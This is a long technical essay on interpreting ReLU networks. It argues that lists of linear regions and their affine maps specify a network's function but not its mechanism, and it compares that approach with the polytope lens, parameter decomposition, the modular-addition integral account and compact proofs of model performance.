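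An advocate could apply the method again and explain the gate of h2 by its own boundary features, (1, −1, 0). The process ends at the first layer, which has no earlier gates to depend on. For (5, 3, 2), h2 is on because x1 exceeds x2, and g2 is on because x1 exceeds x3. Together these facts show that x1 is the largest input, but not that g2 detects whether the larger of x1 and x2 exceeds x3. That description holds for all positive inputs and predicts both sets of boundary features. Finding it requires knowing that the intermediate feature h1 + h2 is the larger of x1 and x2. Researchers have found similar descriptions in trained networks, such as those that do modular addition, where the phase of a periodic feature accounts for the gates.

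In Chu and colleagues' network for boots and bags, the bag-like boundary belongs to a unit in the second hidden layer, so its coefficients hold only for a particular set of first-layer gates. This matters little in their experiment because those gates almost never change.

### When one region holds nearly all the data

The constrained network for coats and pullovers shows how little the gates can matter. One region contains 3,932 coats and 3,942 pullovers, or 98.4% of the training images. The next two largest contain 42 and 18 images, and the remaining 66 are in other regions. The largest region's affine map classifies 89.4% of that region's images correctly, the same as the whole network's accuracy on the training set.

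Chu and colleagues compare the network to a "divide and conquer" strategy: it sets aside a few awkward images so that a linear classifier can separate the rest. They point out that logistic regression with similar constraints was much less accurate. But the network sets aside too few images to explain this. If we used the largest region's map for all 8,000 training images and it misclassified all 126 others, it would still classify 88% correctly, while logistic regression without constraints managed 84.7%. A single linear classifier can therefore do nearly as well as the network, and the weaker results for logistic regression must have more to do with how it was trained.

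The case against the affine map is much weaker for a network like this. A gate that stays on for nearly every image acts linearly on those images, so what makes it switch matters only for the few exceptions. One affine map and a short list of exceptions describe almost everything the network does with its data. Explaining the hidden units would also add little, because a network with constant gates could mix the units' values in many ways without changing its output.

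Few networks are this simple. The one for coats and pullovers had ten hidden units, two classes and constraints that Chu and colleagues chose to make it easier to interpret. An easy task doesn't guarantee a simple network either. Logistic regression separates boots from bags almost perfectly, yet the plain network used 78 gate patterns for them. Jarvis and colleagues' network learned a nonlinear rule even though a linear one was available.

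He and colleagues measured how often training examples share a region as (n − m)/n, where n examples fall in m regions. For the constrained network on coats and pullovers, with 18 patterns for 8,000 images, this fraction is 0.998. In their own experiments with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, it was also close to 1 for the narrowest networks, but it fell almost to zero as they added units. It was near zero for the larger convolutional networks too, so almost every training image had its own region. When they gave trained networks random inputs instead of digits, the fraction was above 0.8. They suggest that training shrinks the regions around the data and leaves distant ones mostly unchanged. If so, each affine map applies to a smaller region near the inputs that people want explained than it does far from them.

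A network with many small regions could still be nearly linear if the maps in those regions were almost the same. Counting regions can't show whether they are, since switching one gate may change the coefficients greatly and switching another may hardly change them. Finding out requires comparing the maps themselves, or applying one image's map to other images and measuring how quickly its predictions become inaccurate.

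## Whether a complete list of regions would be an explanation

A single affine map holds the gates fixed, so it does not show what happens when one of them switches. A complete list of regions gives the boundaries and affine map of every region, so it shows where the network's behaviour changes and what it changes to. Perhaps the complete list therefore explains the network fully, even though a single map explains little.

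Villani and Schoots (2023) take roughly this view in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*. They compute the complete list for small networks and present the result as an advance in "global interpretability". The list fixes the network's output for every input. For network A with positive inputs, it has two entries, and a reader can see from them that the network returns the larger input. It correctly gives 6 at (5, 6), where the map from (5, 3) fails. Villani and Schoots add that comparing two networks' lists can show whether the networks agree on all inputs, which no test set can do.

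A complete list of regions, with the affine map for each, would specify which function a network computes but not how the network computes it, because several networks can compute the same function in different ways.

### Three networks with the same list

Three small networks, A, D and E, return the larger of two positive inputs. Network A starts from x2 and adds any amount by which x1 exceeds it. Network D starts from x1 and adds any amount by which x2 exceeds it. Network E starts from the average of the inputs and adds half the distance between them.

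| | Network A | Network D | Network E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | ReLU(x2), ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2 − x1) | ReLU(x1 + x2), ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) |
| Output | the sum | the sum | half the sum |
| Values of the units at (5, 3) | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 8, 2, 0 |
| Output at (5, 3) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Output at (5, 3), difference units set to zero | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Output at (5, 6), difference units set to zero | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

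For positive inputs, all three networks have the map (1, 0) where x1 is larger and (0, 1) where x2 is larger, with the boundary at x1 = x2. Their region lists are therefore the same.

The last two rows show what happens if we force every unit that computes a difference to output zero. Nobody could predict these numbers from the list, because all three networks have the same list but output 3, 5 and 4 at the same input. Someone who knows what the hidden units compute can predict them easily, because without the difference units each network returns its starting value, which is x2 in network A, x1 in network D and the average of the two in network E.

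There are infinitely many such networks, because adding a fraction t of network A's output to a fraction 1 − t of network D's still gives the maximum. If we set the difference units to zero, the combined network returns tx2 + (1 − t)x1, which at (5, 3) can be any number from 3 to 5, depending on t. Network E is the case where t = 1/2, with the two starting values merged into one unit.

One could fairly say that these networks share a mechanism at a coarser level, since each adds an excess to a starting value. That description is enough for some purposes. But it describes the hidden units, and the region list is not evidence for it, because other networks with the same list do not work this way.

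### Building a network out of its regions

Villani and Schoots' own construction is one of them. They prove that any ReLU network can be rewritten as a network with three hidden layers, using its region list as the blueprint. The first layer checks the input against every boundary. The second has one unit for each region, which is zero only when the input lies in that region. The third computes the affine maps of all the regions and subtracts infinity times the matching second-layer unit, so that only the right map gets through the ReLU. (The construction needs infinite weights, which the programming language Python allows.)

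To find the maximum of two positive inputs, this network computes both x1 and x2 and then discards the smaller. If we set to zero the units that compare the inputs, the network discards neither, and the output at (5, 3) is 5 + 3 = 8. The same region list is therefore compatible with a fourth answer.

Villani and Schoots are right to call the shallow network transparent, but it shows only its own mechanism. They acknowledge that functionally identical networks with different architectures can all lead to the same shallow network, and they treat it as a representative of the whole group. It therefore can't show how network A differs from network D. They also observe that a deep network builds complex concepts out of simpler ones, and that these concepts can be "rearranged horizontally" without changing what the network does. But the rearrangement destroys the order in which the deep network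 builds its concepts, and an account of the original mechanism would have to describe that order.

### When the regions reveal the weights

The boundary between two regions doesn't reveal which of these networks we have because

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

If we replace a unit with its mirror image, which is on where the original was off, the output changes by an affine function, which other units can cancel. The boundary and the change of slope across it stay the same. The units that supply the starting values are on for every positive input, so they create no boundary there.

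More becomes visible if we allow negative inputs. The full version of network A subtracts ReLU(−x2), so two of its gates switch where x2 is zero. The corresponding version of network D has gates that switch where x1 is zero. Both versions return the maximum everywhere, but if we define regions by gate patterns, their region lists differ. (Villani and Schoots claim that their algorithm turns all functionally identical networks into the same shallow network. This example shows that the claim needs an extra step, which merges neighbouring regions that have the same map.)

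In deeper networks, such traces can be enough to recover the whole network. Rolnick and Körding showed that the bends in the boundaries often allow someone to reconstruct the hidden layers, apart from the order and scale of the units. A region list can therefore sometimes determine the mechanism, but it helps only by leading back to the weights, which the person who compiled it usually had from the start. That person would still have to find out what the units detect.

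### How long the list is

Even where the list contains enough information, someone has to be able to produce and read it. Villani and Schoots' algorithm searches through the 2^N conceivable gate patterns of a network with N hidden units, discarding impossible combinations as early as it can. On networks with random weights, its running time grew exponentially with the number of units. The algorithm took about 100 seconds on an ordinary computer for a network with six units in one of the first two layers, five in the other, and a small third layer.

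Most networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum, which grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick prove that at the start of training the average number of activation patterns is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. In their experiments, the count stayed close to this bound during training, even on tasks expected to increase it. For a network with 200 hidden units and two inputs, the bound is 40,000, a tiny fraction of the 2^200 possible combinations of active and inactive units. But for an image of 784 pixels, the bound is 200^784, which is much larger than 2^200 and so doesn't limit the count.

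Each entry is also long. The image classifier described earlier, with two hidden layers of 100 units, has 89,400 weights and 210 biases. One region's affine map has 7,850 numbers, so the maps of twelve regions contain more numbers than the whole network. Each entry also includes the region's boundaries, given by up to 200 inequalities of 785 numbers each.

Keeping only the regions that contain real data would still leave a long list for raw images of digits, where Barua and colleagues found nearly one region per image. Villani and Schoots describe a region briefly by drawing the smallest box that contains it. They did this for a network trained on two measurements of irises, whose test flowers fell into only five regions. They concede that the box is a coarse summary that gets worse with more inputs, and that there is a trade-off between keeping a region's description short and keeping it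 faithful. Researchers often take a short description as a sign of understanding, and by that measure the region list does badly.

### The polytope lens

Perhaps the regions should be read in groups. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They wanted a unit of description that accounts for a network's nonlinearities, and they saw problems with the usual units, neurons and directions. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, as Olah and colleagues had found in InceptionV1. A direction, which combines neurons, often has a single meaning, but that meaning can depend on the size of the activations. When Black and colleagues scaled a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar without changing their direction, InceptionV1 classified the photograph as a cheetah.

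Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar affine maps. Two regions that share a boundary usually differ in a single gate, so their maps should usually be similar. A network can therefore treat two inputs alike by sending them to nearby regions of a hidden layer's activation space. To find such groups, Black and colleagues record the gates of a chosen run of layers as a string of ones and zeros, which they call a spline code. Two codes are close if they differ in few places.

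They derived three predictions from this idea. The first was that a direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with one meaning. They collected activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and clustered them with a standard algorithm. Most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal or, in the language model, strings of DNA. Clustering the spline codes also worked, although the codes discard the size of every activation. In early layers of GPT-2 small, one cluster contained "http" and "https". In later layers, another contained different words for groups of patients in medical trials.

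These clusters are weaker evidence for the polytope lens than they seem. Black and colleagues point out that a network treats sufficiently similar activations in similar ways, so any method that groups nearby points should find coherent clusters. They also extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 small by a method that does not use regions. These directions also mostly had a single meaning, which they kept across that layer's regions. In addition, GPT-2 uses a smooth relative of the ReLU, so the boundaries between its regions are gradual.

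The second prediction was that networks place more boundaries between things with different meanings. To test it, Black and colleagues took pairs of images, counted the gates that differed between them and divided that count by the distance between their activations. In the trained InceptionV1, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. An untrained network did not show this pattern. The difference grew in layers nearer the output, as one would expect if early layers deal with lines and curves that many classes share. Black and colleagues call the difference "small, but significant". The p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁶ is very strong evidence that a difference exists, but it does not measure how large the difference is. A small difference in density would not let anyone locate the border between two meanings by looking for boundaries.

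The third prediction, about scale, held only partly. If boundaries mark the limits within which a direction keeps its meaning, scaling an activation should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. When Black and colleagues shrank an activation towards zero, they found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway, which untrained networks lacked. But when they enlarged the activation, the predicted class often changed where there were few boundaries. They suggest that even small differences between maps can move large activations a long way.

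The most important difficulty, which Black and colleagues acknowledge, is that regions describe the network completely but don't yet provide "features that can be understood independently". An activation belongs to only one cluster, so clustering amounts to allowing one feature at a time. Suppose a network represents 20 properties of an image, any of which can be present or absent. Describing it by features takes 20 entries, each of which someone can study separately, while giving every combination its own cluster takes 2^20 clusters, or more than a million. Black and colleagues also wrote that they were not sure whether the gains of the polytope lens outweighed its drawbacks.

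### Later evidence about regions

Every ReLU network, even one with random weights, has polytopes, so their existence doesn't show that they are useful units of meaning. In transformers, normalisation is another reason for doubt, because it rescales activations before each layer. This preserves an activation's direction but may move it into another region. In an online discussion of the paper, Sharkey accepted that this could favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes, but replied that a network can have both and that the polytope lens matters only for explaining what a perfectly linear model can't.

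Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, give a better idea of how fine the polytopes are. They took two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They then replaced the model's activations after the first layer with mixtures of the two prompts' activations, moving from the first prompt to the second in small steps. For prompts with different meanings, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They call the flat stretches "stable regions". In a small Qwen2 model, crossing one border between stable regions typically switched hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer.

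If most gates along the path can switch without much effect on the output, a list with a new entry for each switch records much irrelevant detail. The evidence for this is indirect, as Janiak and colleagues say. They did not measure the size of either kind of region, and they counted only gates whose state differed between the two ends of the path, which gives a lower bound on the number that switched. The jumps became sharper with model size in OLMo and Qwen2, and with further training in the two OLMo models they followed. They saw similar results in several other families, but not in Gemma. Stable regions are defined by the model's output, so they show which differences affect the output but not how the model processes those differences.

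### From regions to weights

Sharkey and Dan Braun, who both worked on the polytope paper, have since turned from polytopes to parameter decomposition, which splits up the network's weights. In an interview with Filan (2025), *41 - Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey said he and his colleagues changed approach because they had become dissatisfied with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking activations into features. He said working on the weights puts more focus on the computations and less on their results.

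Their first method, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, writes all the weights of a network as a sum of components, each of which is meant to be one mechanism. Training pushes the components towards three properties:

- Together they add up to the network's weights.
- Only a few of them are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
- Each is simple, which in practice means that its matrices have low rank.

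A component can span several layers. For example, if a language model has stored the fact that the sky is blue, one component should hold that fact, and removing that component should change nothing on inputs where the model doesn't use the fact.

The first property distinguishes this approach from a region list. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* notes that different weights may produce the same behaviour, so matching a network's weights is a stricter requirement than matching its outputs. Networks A, D and E have the same region list but different weights, so components that add up to the weights of one cannot add up to the weights of another.

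The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with small errors. One of these models computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so not every function could have its own neuron. However, some components mixed two functions, and the method required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for realistic networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more robust method that requires less computation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that this newer method uses rank-one pieces and trains a function to estimate which pieces are needed for each input, instead of fixing the number needed in advance.

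*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete but very small language model, a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary for each token. Many had a recognisable role. For instance, two pieces in the second layer together detect the word "it" followed by a form of "to be".

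Their paper also sharpens the earlier warning that components can match a network perfectly and have nothing to do with its mechanisms, and its version applies almost directly to region lists. Someone could invent a separate component for every training input, chosen to reproduce the network's output there, but the result would be a "giant lookup table". A region list is better than this because its maps come from the network's weights and hold for new inputs, but it still has a separate entry for every region.

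To exclude lookup tables, Bushnaq and colleagues require that removing any combination of the pieces an input doesn't need leaves the output unchanged. So if one set of pieces accounts for one input and a second set for another, both sets together should still give the right output for each.

Network A shows the difference. Its output at (5, 3) needs both h1 and h2, while its output at (5, 6) needs only h1. Together, these explanations include both units, which correctly give 5 at the first point and 6 at the second. The corresponding affine maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and adding them gives (1, 1), which incorrectly gives 8 and 11. The region boundaries prevent this error by selecting one map at a time, but each entry then has to be read alone, so reading more entries never explains how the network's parts work together.

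Knowing the parts should also make it possible to change them. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part that helps the model complete emoticons and edited it by hand so that the model would continue with the letter "o". The edit worked, but it had more side effects than conventional retraining on 947 examples. Retraining on only 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues admit they picked a favourable case. Still, the edit is a small practical version of the test on networks A, D and E, and a list of regions would not have shown them which weights to change.

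The decomposition is much less accurate than a region list. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed pieces that the method had marked as unneeded, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on how they chose what to remove. An automated search for the most damaging combination of these pieces to remove could also ruin the predictions if it ran long enough, so the decomposition does not fully meet its own requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how strictly it should, because a long enough search can exploit small effects that rarely matter.

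The method also doesn't yet explain the nonlinear steps. Bushnaq and colleagues can trace how strongly one piece influences another on a given input, but they can't calculate the model's output from a diagram of these influences, so they call their explanations incomplete. They have only begun to study how several pieces that feed into the same neuron together determine how far it activates. The polytope lens was an attempt to deal with this same problem.

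## Modular addition described by regions and by features

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a layer of ReLU units in a small transformer combines its inputs. The transformer adds two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and returns the remainder after division by 59. For 30 and 40 the answer is 11, because 70 is 59 + 11. They trained the network on 80% of the possible pairs, and it learned to answer all of them correctly.

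The network has one layer. Its attention weights are fixed at 1/2 for every input, so attention only averages the vectors of the two numbers. The average goes to 512 ReLU units, and a final matrix turns their outputs into 59 scores, one for each possible answer. The network outputs the answer with the highest score. A second path bypasses the ReLU units, but it contributes little to the scores.

### One matrix for each pair

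With constant attention, the ReLU is the only nonlinear step, so the local affine map can be derived by freezing only the gates. The input is a list of 59 entries, with a 1 for each of the two numbers (or a 2 if they are the same) and zeros elsewhere. Running the network on a pair determines the 512 gates. Multiplying out the matrices with those gates frozen gives a 59 × 59 matrix A and a vector b of 59 constants, which together return the pair's scores exactly. The order of the two numbers makes no difference, so there are 59 × 60 / 2 = 1,770 pairs.

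For the pair 3 and 8, multiplying A by the input adds the column for 3 to the column for 8. The other 57 columns don't affect the result. They show what scores other pairs would get if they had the same gates as 3 and 8, but the matrix doesn't show which pairs do. In earlier examples, a region covered a continuous range of inputs, so one map could account for many of them. This network receives only 1,770 separate inputs, so the map for a region that contains just one of them accounts for a single sum.

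The 1,770 matrices have about 6.2 million coefficients. The network's path through the ReLU units can be written as two matrices of 512 by 59, or about 60,000 numbers, so the list of maps is roughly a hundred times as long as those two matrices. Compiling the list also requires running the network on every pair, which already gives all the answers. Yip and colleagues call a description of the ReLU layer by its output on every possible input a "null interpretation", which provides no understanding of how the layer works. They were referring to tables of outputs, but a list of affine maps comes from the same 1,770 runs and treats each pair as a separate case.

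Someone searching the matrices would probably find patterns, because the matrices come from highly regular weights. Those patterns would then be the explanation, and it is easier to look for them directly in the weights.

### Numbers as angles

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a similar transformer represents numbers as angles, and its method became known as the "clock" algorithm. The same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with constant attention use the angles differently, in what became known as the "pizza" algorithm. According to Yip and colleagues, both studies described the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs but not how the layer computes the outputs from the inputs. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed what the layer does by running it on every input.

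The network places each number on four circles, each with 59 evenly spaced marks, using frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. At frequency 12, adding one to a number moves it 12 marks around the circle, or about 73 degrees. The number 3 is then at about 220 degrees, and 8 is at about 226 degrees after passing the start once. If adding one moves a number by the angle k, the number a is at the angle ka, and the network represents it by the coordinates cos(ka) and sin(ka).

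Attention averages the points for the two numbers a and b. By a standard identity,

(cos(ka) + cos(kb)) / 2 = cos(k(a − b)/2) cos(k(a + b)/2),

and the same holds for the sines, with sin(k(a + b)/2) as the last factor. The averaged point therefore lies in the direction k(a + b)/2, or in the opposite direction if cos(k(a − b)/2) is negative. For 3 and 8 it is at 223 degrees, halfway between them. Doubling this gives 446 degrees, or 86 after a full turn is taken off, and apart from rounding that is the position of 11. Doubling gives the right angle for every pair, because twice k(a + b)/2 is k(a + b), and two opposite directions become the same direction when doubled. The network has only to double an angle, which no linear function of the coordinates can do.

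This is the job of the ReLU units. Each responds mainly to one frequency and has a phase φ, so its preactivation is proportional to

cos(k(a − b)/2) cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ).

The unit responds most strongly when the averaged point lies in the direction −φ, which we call the unit's direction. Its output adds to the score of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ). The phase is φ on the input side and 2φ on the output side, which doubles the angle.

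### The integral

A single unit estimates the sum poorly. But more than a hundred units share each frequency, with phases all around the circle, so adding their contributions approximates an integral over the phase φ.

To find its value, write s for k(a + b)/2 and t for kc, and suppose first that cos(k(a − b)/2) is positive. This factor is the same for every unit at the frequency, so it can be moved outside the ReLU. What remains is the integral, over a full turn, of

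ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ).

Now measure the angle from the averaged point by setting θ = s + φ. The integrand becomes

ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ − (2s − t)).

The ReLU sets half of the turn to zero, which leaves the values of θ from −π/2 to π/2. The second cosine expands to

cos(2θ) cos(2s − t) + sin(2θ) sin(2s − t).

The sine term contributes nothing, because cos θ sin(2θ) takes opposite values at θ and −θ. The factor cos(2s − t) doesn't depend on θ, so the only integral left is that of cos θ cos(2θ), which equals (cos θ + cos(3θ))/2. From −π/2 to π/2, cos θ integrates to 2 and cos(3θ) to −2/3, and half their sum is 2/3. Since 2s − t is k(a + b − c), the result is

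(2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)).

If cos(k(a − b)/2) is negative, the ReLU keeps the other half of the turn. Shifting θ by half a turn shifts 2θ by a full turn, so the result is the same. The frequency's contribution to the score of c is therefore proportional to |cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c)). Without the ReLU, the two halves would cancel and the integral would be zero.

The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. One frequency would leave little margin for error, because at frequency 12 an answer that is 5 too high still gets 0.99. At frequency 18 the same wrong answer gets −0.99, so the sum over the four frequencies rules it out. The formula needs only four frequencies and a strength for each, instead of about 60,000 weights.

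### How closely the network follows the formula

The formula is an idealisation, and Yip and colleagues measured how far the trained network departs from it. For most units, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the preactivation and more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, with an R² above 0.99.

At frequency 12, neighbouring phases are on average 0.054 radians (about 3 degrees) apart, with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is about as uneven as phases scattered at random. The units therefore cover the whole circle but are not evenly spaced.

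A sum over unevenly spaced units approximates the integral with an error that can be bounded. Each unit can be drawn as a rectangle, with a width set by the unit's weights and a height equal to the curve's value at the unit's phase. The network computes the total area of the rectangles, and the integral is the area under the curve. The slope of the curve is never more than 2 for any a, b and c. This limits the error of each rectangle, so one pass through the units gives a bound that holds for every pair. The bound also includes a term for the small mismatch between the output phases and twice the input phases.

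| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running every pair | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Bound calculated from the weights | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The errors are measured as fractions of the integral's average size, so a bound of 1 or more would be useless. These bounds are below 1, but roughly ten or more times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of the integration. If the rectangles cover one stretch of the curve too densely and the next too thinly, the errors partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues have no quick way to calculate by how much. The bounds also cover only how closely the ReLU layer follows the integral, so they don't guarantee that the network adds correctly.

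To see whether this network was typical, Yip and colleagues trained 150 more from different random starting points. Of the 151 networks, counting the original, 100 had the same main frequency for input and output in every unit, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. In 78 of the 100, the phases also matched closely (an R² above 0.9) at all key frequencies, so the account fits in full detail in about half of all 151. The integral itself was more robust, with actual errors all below 0.1 for 82% of the 358 key frequencies in the 100 networks. Yip and colleagues conclude that numerical integration appears in most of the trained networks, which seems fair if some imperfect cases count.

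Even in the main network, the formula overstates how much the scores shrink when two numbers are nearly opposite each other on a circle, as 3 and 30 are at frequency 12. The average of their positions is then close to the centre, so the formula gives small scores, but the real scores hardly shrink. A formula without the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| fits them better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86.

The difference comes from a weaker second response in each unit, usually at twice its main frequency. This adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c)). For 3 and 30, cos(k(a − b)) is almost −1, so the extra term supports the correct answer where the main term fails. The other circles also help because at frequency 22 the same two numbers are only 24 degrees apart.

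### Why a unit is on

A rule for the gates follows from these formulas, although Yip and colleagues do not put it this way. To a good approximation, a unit is on when

cos(k(a − b)/2) cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ) > 0.

The unit is on when its direction lies within a quarter turn of k(a + b)/2 if the first factor is positive, or of the opposite angle if it is negative. In both cases, the unit points to the same side of the centre as the averaged point, as about half the units do for any pair.

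For 3 and 8, the averaged point at frequency 12 is at 223 degrees, so the units with directions between 133 and 313 degrees are on. Changing 8 to 9 moves the point to 259 degrees, so the units between 133 and 169 degrees turn off and those between 313 and 349 turn on. There is a unit about every 3 degrees, so each group has about twelve. We can work this out without running the network on 3 and 9, whereas the region description just lists the gates for 3 and 9 as another entry.

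Chu and colleagues' boundary features, which explain a gate by the coefficients in its inequality, would give part of this answer. In a network with one hidden layer, these features are the units' input weights, 512 lists of 59 numbers each. The feature account adds that each list traces a cosine wave, the waves share four frequencies, and their phases go all the way around the circle. It also describes each unit as detecting whether the average of the two numbers lies on the unit's side of the centre.

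The gate rule even predicts the affine maps. Let u be the direction of the averaged point at frequency k. Adding up the units within a quarter turn of u, again as an integral, shows that this frequency contributes to the coefficient linking the number j to the answer c in proportion to

cos(k(j − c) + u) − (1/3) cos(k(j + c) − 3u).

The 1,770 matrices are therefore approximately one formula with different values of u. The formula also shows the error from using the matrix for 3 and 8 on 3 and 9. At frequency 12, the score from that matrix peaks 56 degrees beyond the position of 11, but the correct answer, 12, is 73 degrees beyond it.

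The rule is least reliable when preactivations are close to zero, because the weaker second response can then determine the gate. Preactivations are close to zero for units about a quarter turn from the averaged point, and for all the units at a frequency when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Comparing the predicted gates with the real ones for all 1,770 pairs would test the rule directly. Counting the distinct gate patterns would also test it. If the rule were exact, two pairs with the same sum would have the same gates whenever cos(k(a − b)/2) had the same signs at all four frequencies, so at most 59 × 2⁴ = 944 patterns could occur.

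### Replacing the ReLU

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same structure in a simpler network with 512 ReLU units and no attention, which they trained to add modulo 23. Each unit had one frequency, its output phase was twice its input phase, and the phases were spread almost uniformly. This network used all 11 available frequencies instead of a handful.

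They then replaced the ReLU with other functions, without retraining. With |x| or x², the network still answered every pair correctly. With x or x³, it was right only about 4% of the time, no better than guessing. The integral explains why. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the contributions of the x term cancel when the phases are spread around the circle. The network therefore needs a function with a part that has the same value at x and −x, which |x| and x² have but x and x³ do not.

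Replacing the ReLU with x holds every gate on, and the network then fails, which confirms that it can't add without a nonlinearity. Replacing the ReLU with x² removes the gates, but the network still works. In this network, gates are therefore only one way of producing the kind of nonlinearity that the method requires. No one could have learned this from a complete list of gate patterns and affine maps, because the list describes the network only with its ReLUs in place.

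*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) supports the idea that the phases need no fine adjustment. It considers ReLU networks in which each unit has a separate random phase for each of the two numbers and an output phase equal to the sum of those two phases, and proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows.

Existing work only partly explains why training produces such units. He, Wang and colleagues describe a competition between frequencies within each unit. The unit's random starting weights contain every frequency, and all of them grow during training, but the one that starts out strongest and with the best-matched phases grows fastest and comes to dominate the unit. Most of their analysis uses x² in place of the ReLU and assumes small starting weights. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) reports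 that training a single neuron on the task does not always lead to a single frequency.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Yip and colleagues calculated bounds much looser than the errors they could measure because they were following an idea from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024). *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes that anyone who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about its behaviour without trying every input, and that a shorter proof and a stronger guarantee indicate better understanding.

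Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers with attention but no ReLU layer. Each returns the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The models solve the task by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying the numbers they attend to. A proof consists of a general argument and a calculation on a model's weights, which produces a minimum accuracy that the model is certain to reach. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They devised 102 kinds of proof, of which these three show the pattern:

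| Proof | Knowledge of the mechanism | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | none | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | the model splits into three paths that can be checked separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | also how attention depends on the size of a number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The names refer to how the work grows with the number of possible values. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers, because a model that is right on the relevant inputs of this kind must also be right on the rest. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic one, but its guarantee is much weaker.

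Shorter proofs thus relied on more knowledge of the mechanism and gave looser bounds. The bounds were looser because a short proof simplifies the model and must then use a worst-case bound for everything the simplification omits. Among proofs of the same kind, however, a more accurate picture of the model gave a tighter bound. For instance, several proofs treat one of the attention matrices as if it had rank one, and their bounds tended to be tighter for models in which that matrix was closer to rank one.

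Brute force soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof took under two minutes for these models and still guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

On this scale, the region description of the modular addition network belongs with brute force. It is exact, but obtaining it requires running the network on every pair, and the work grows with the number of pairs multiplied by the size of the layer. The integral gives a bound for all pairs from a single pass through the units. With 1,770 pairs, either calculation is quick, and the difference in work would matter only for a much larger modulus. But this difference shows that the feature account contains information about untried pairs, which the list of maps lacks.

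### Compactness as a proxy

One can object that proof length is not the same as understanding, because the measurement involves no human reader and a short calculation could still be baffling. The method also produces two numbers, a length and a bound, and shortening the proof tends to weaken the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them as measures of an explanation's simplicity and accuracy, and acknowledges this trade-off. There is no established way to decide whether a guarantee of 95% from 2²⁵ operations reflects more understanding than one of 70% from 2²¹.

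A bound can also be loose for reasons other than a poor explanation. Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices that the model multiplies together, and each simplification introduced a small error. They did not know how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst case, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the guarantee useless. This problem is likely to get worse as models get larger.

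Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the method to test competing explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two permutations of five objects, a task related to modular addition. Earlier researchers had proposed different accounts of how such networks do this. Wu and colleagues turned one of these accounts and their own new one into proofs. The proofs based on the older account gave no accuracy guarantee for any of the networks, while those based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time brute force took.

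Wu and colleagues do not conclude that the older account is wrong. Its observations about individual units are correct, and the choices involved in turning an informal explanation into a proof may have weakened the bound unnecessarily. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a worthless bound as only weak evidence against it. Earlier researchers supported the older account with experiments that change a network's internal activity, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network to which that account could not apply, so such results are only weak evidence for it.

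For about half of the networks, proofs based on the new account also guaranteed nothing. When Wu and colleagues inspected these networks, they found that many had a structure the account did not describe. They would have missed this if they had accepted the account just because it was plausible.

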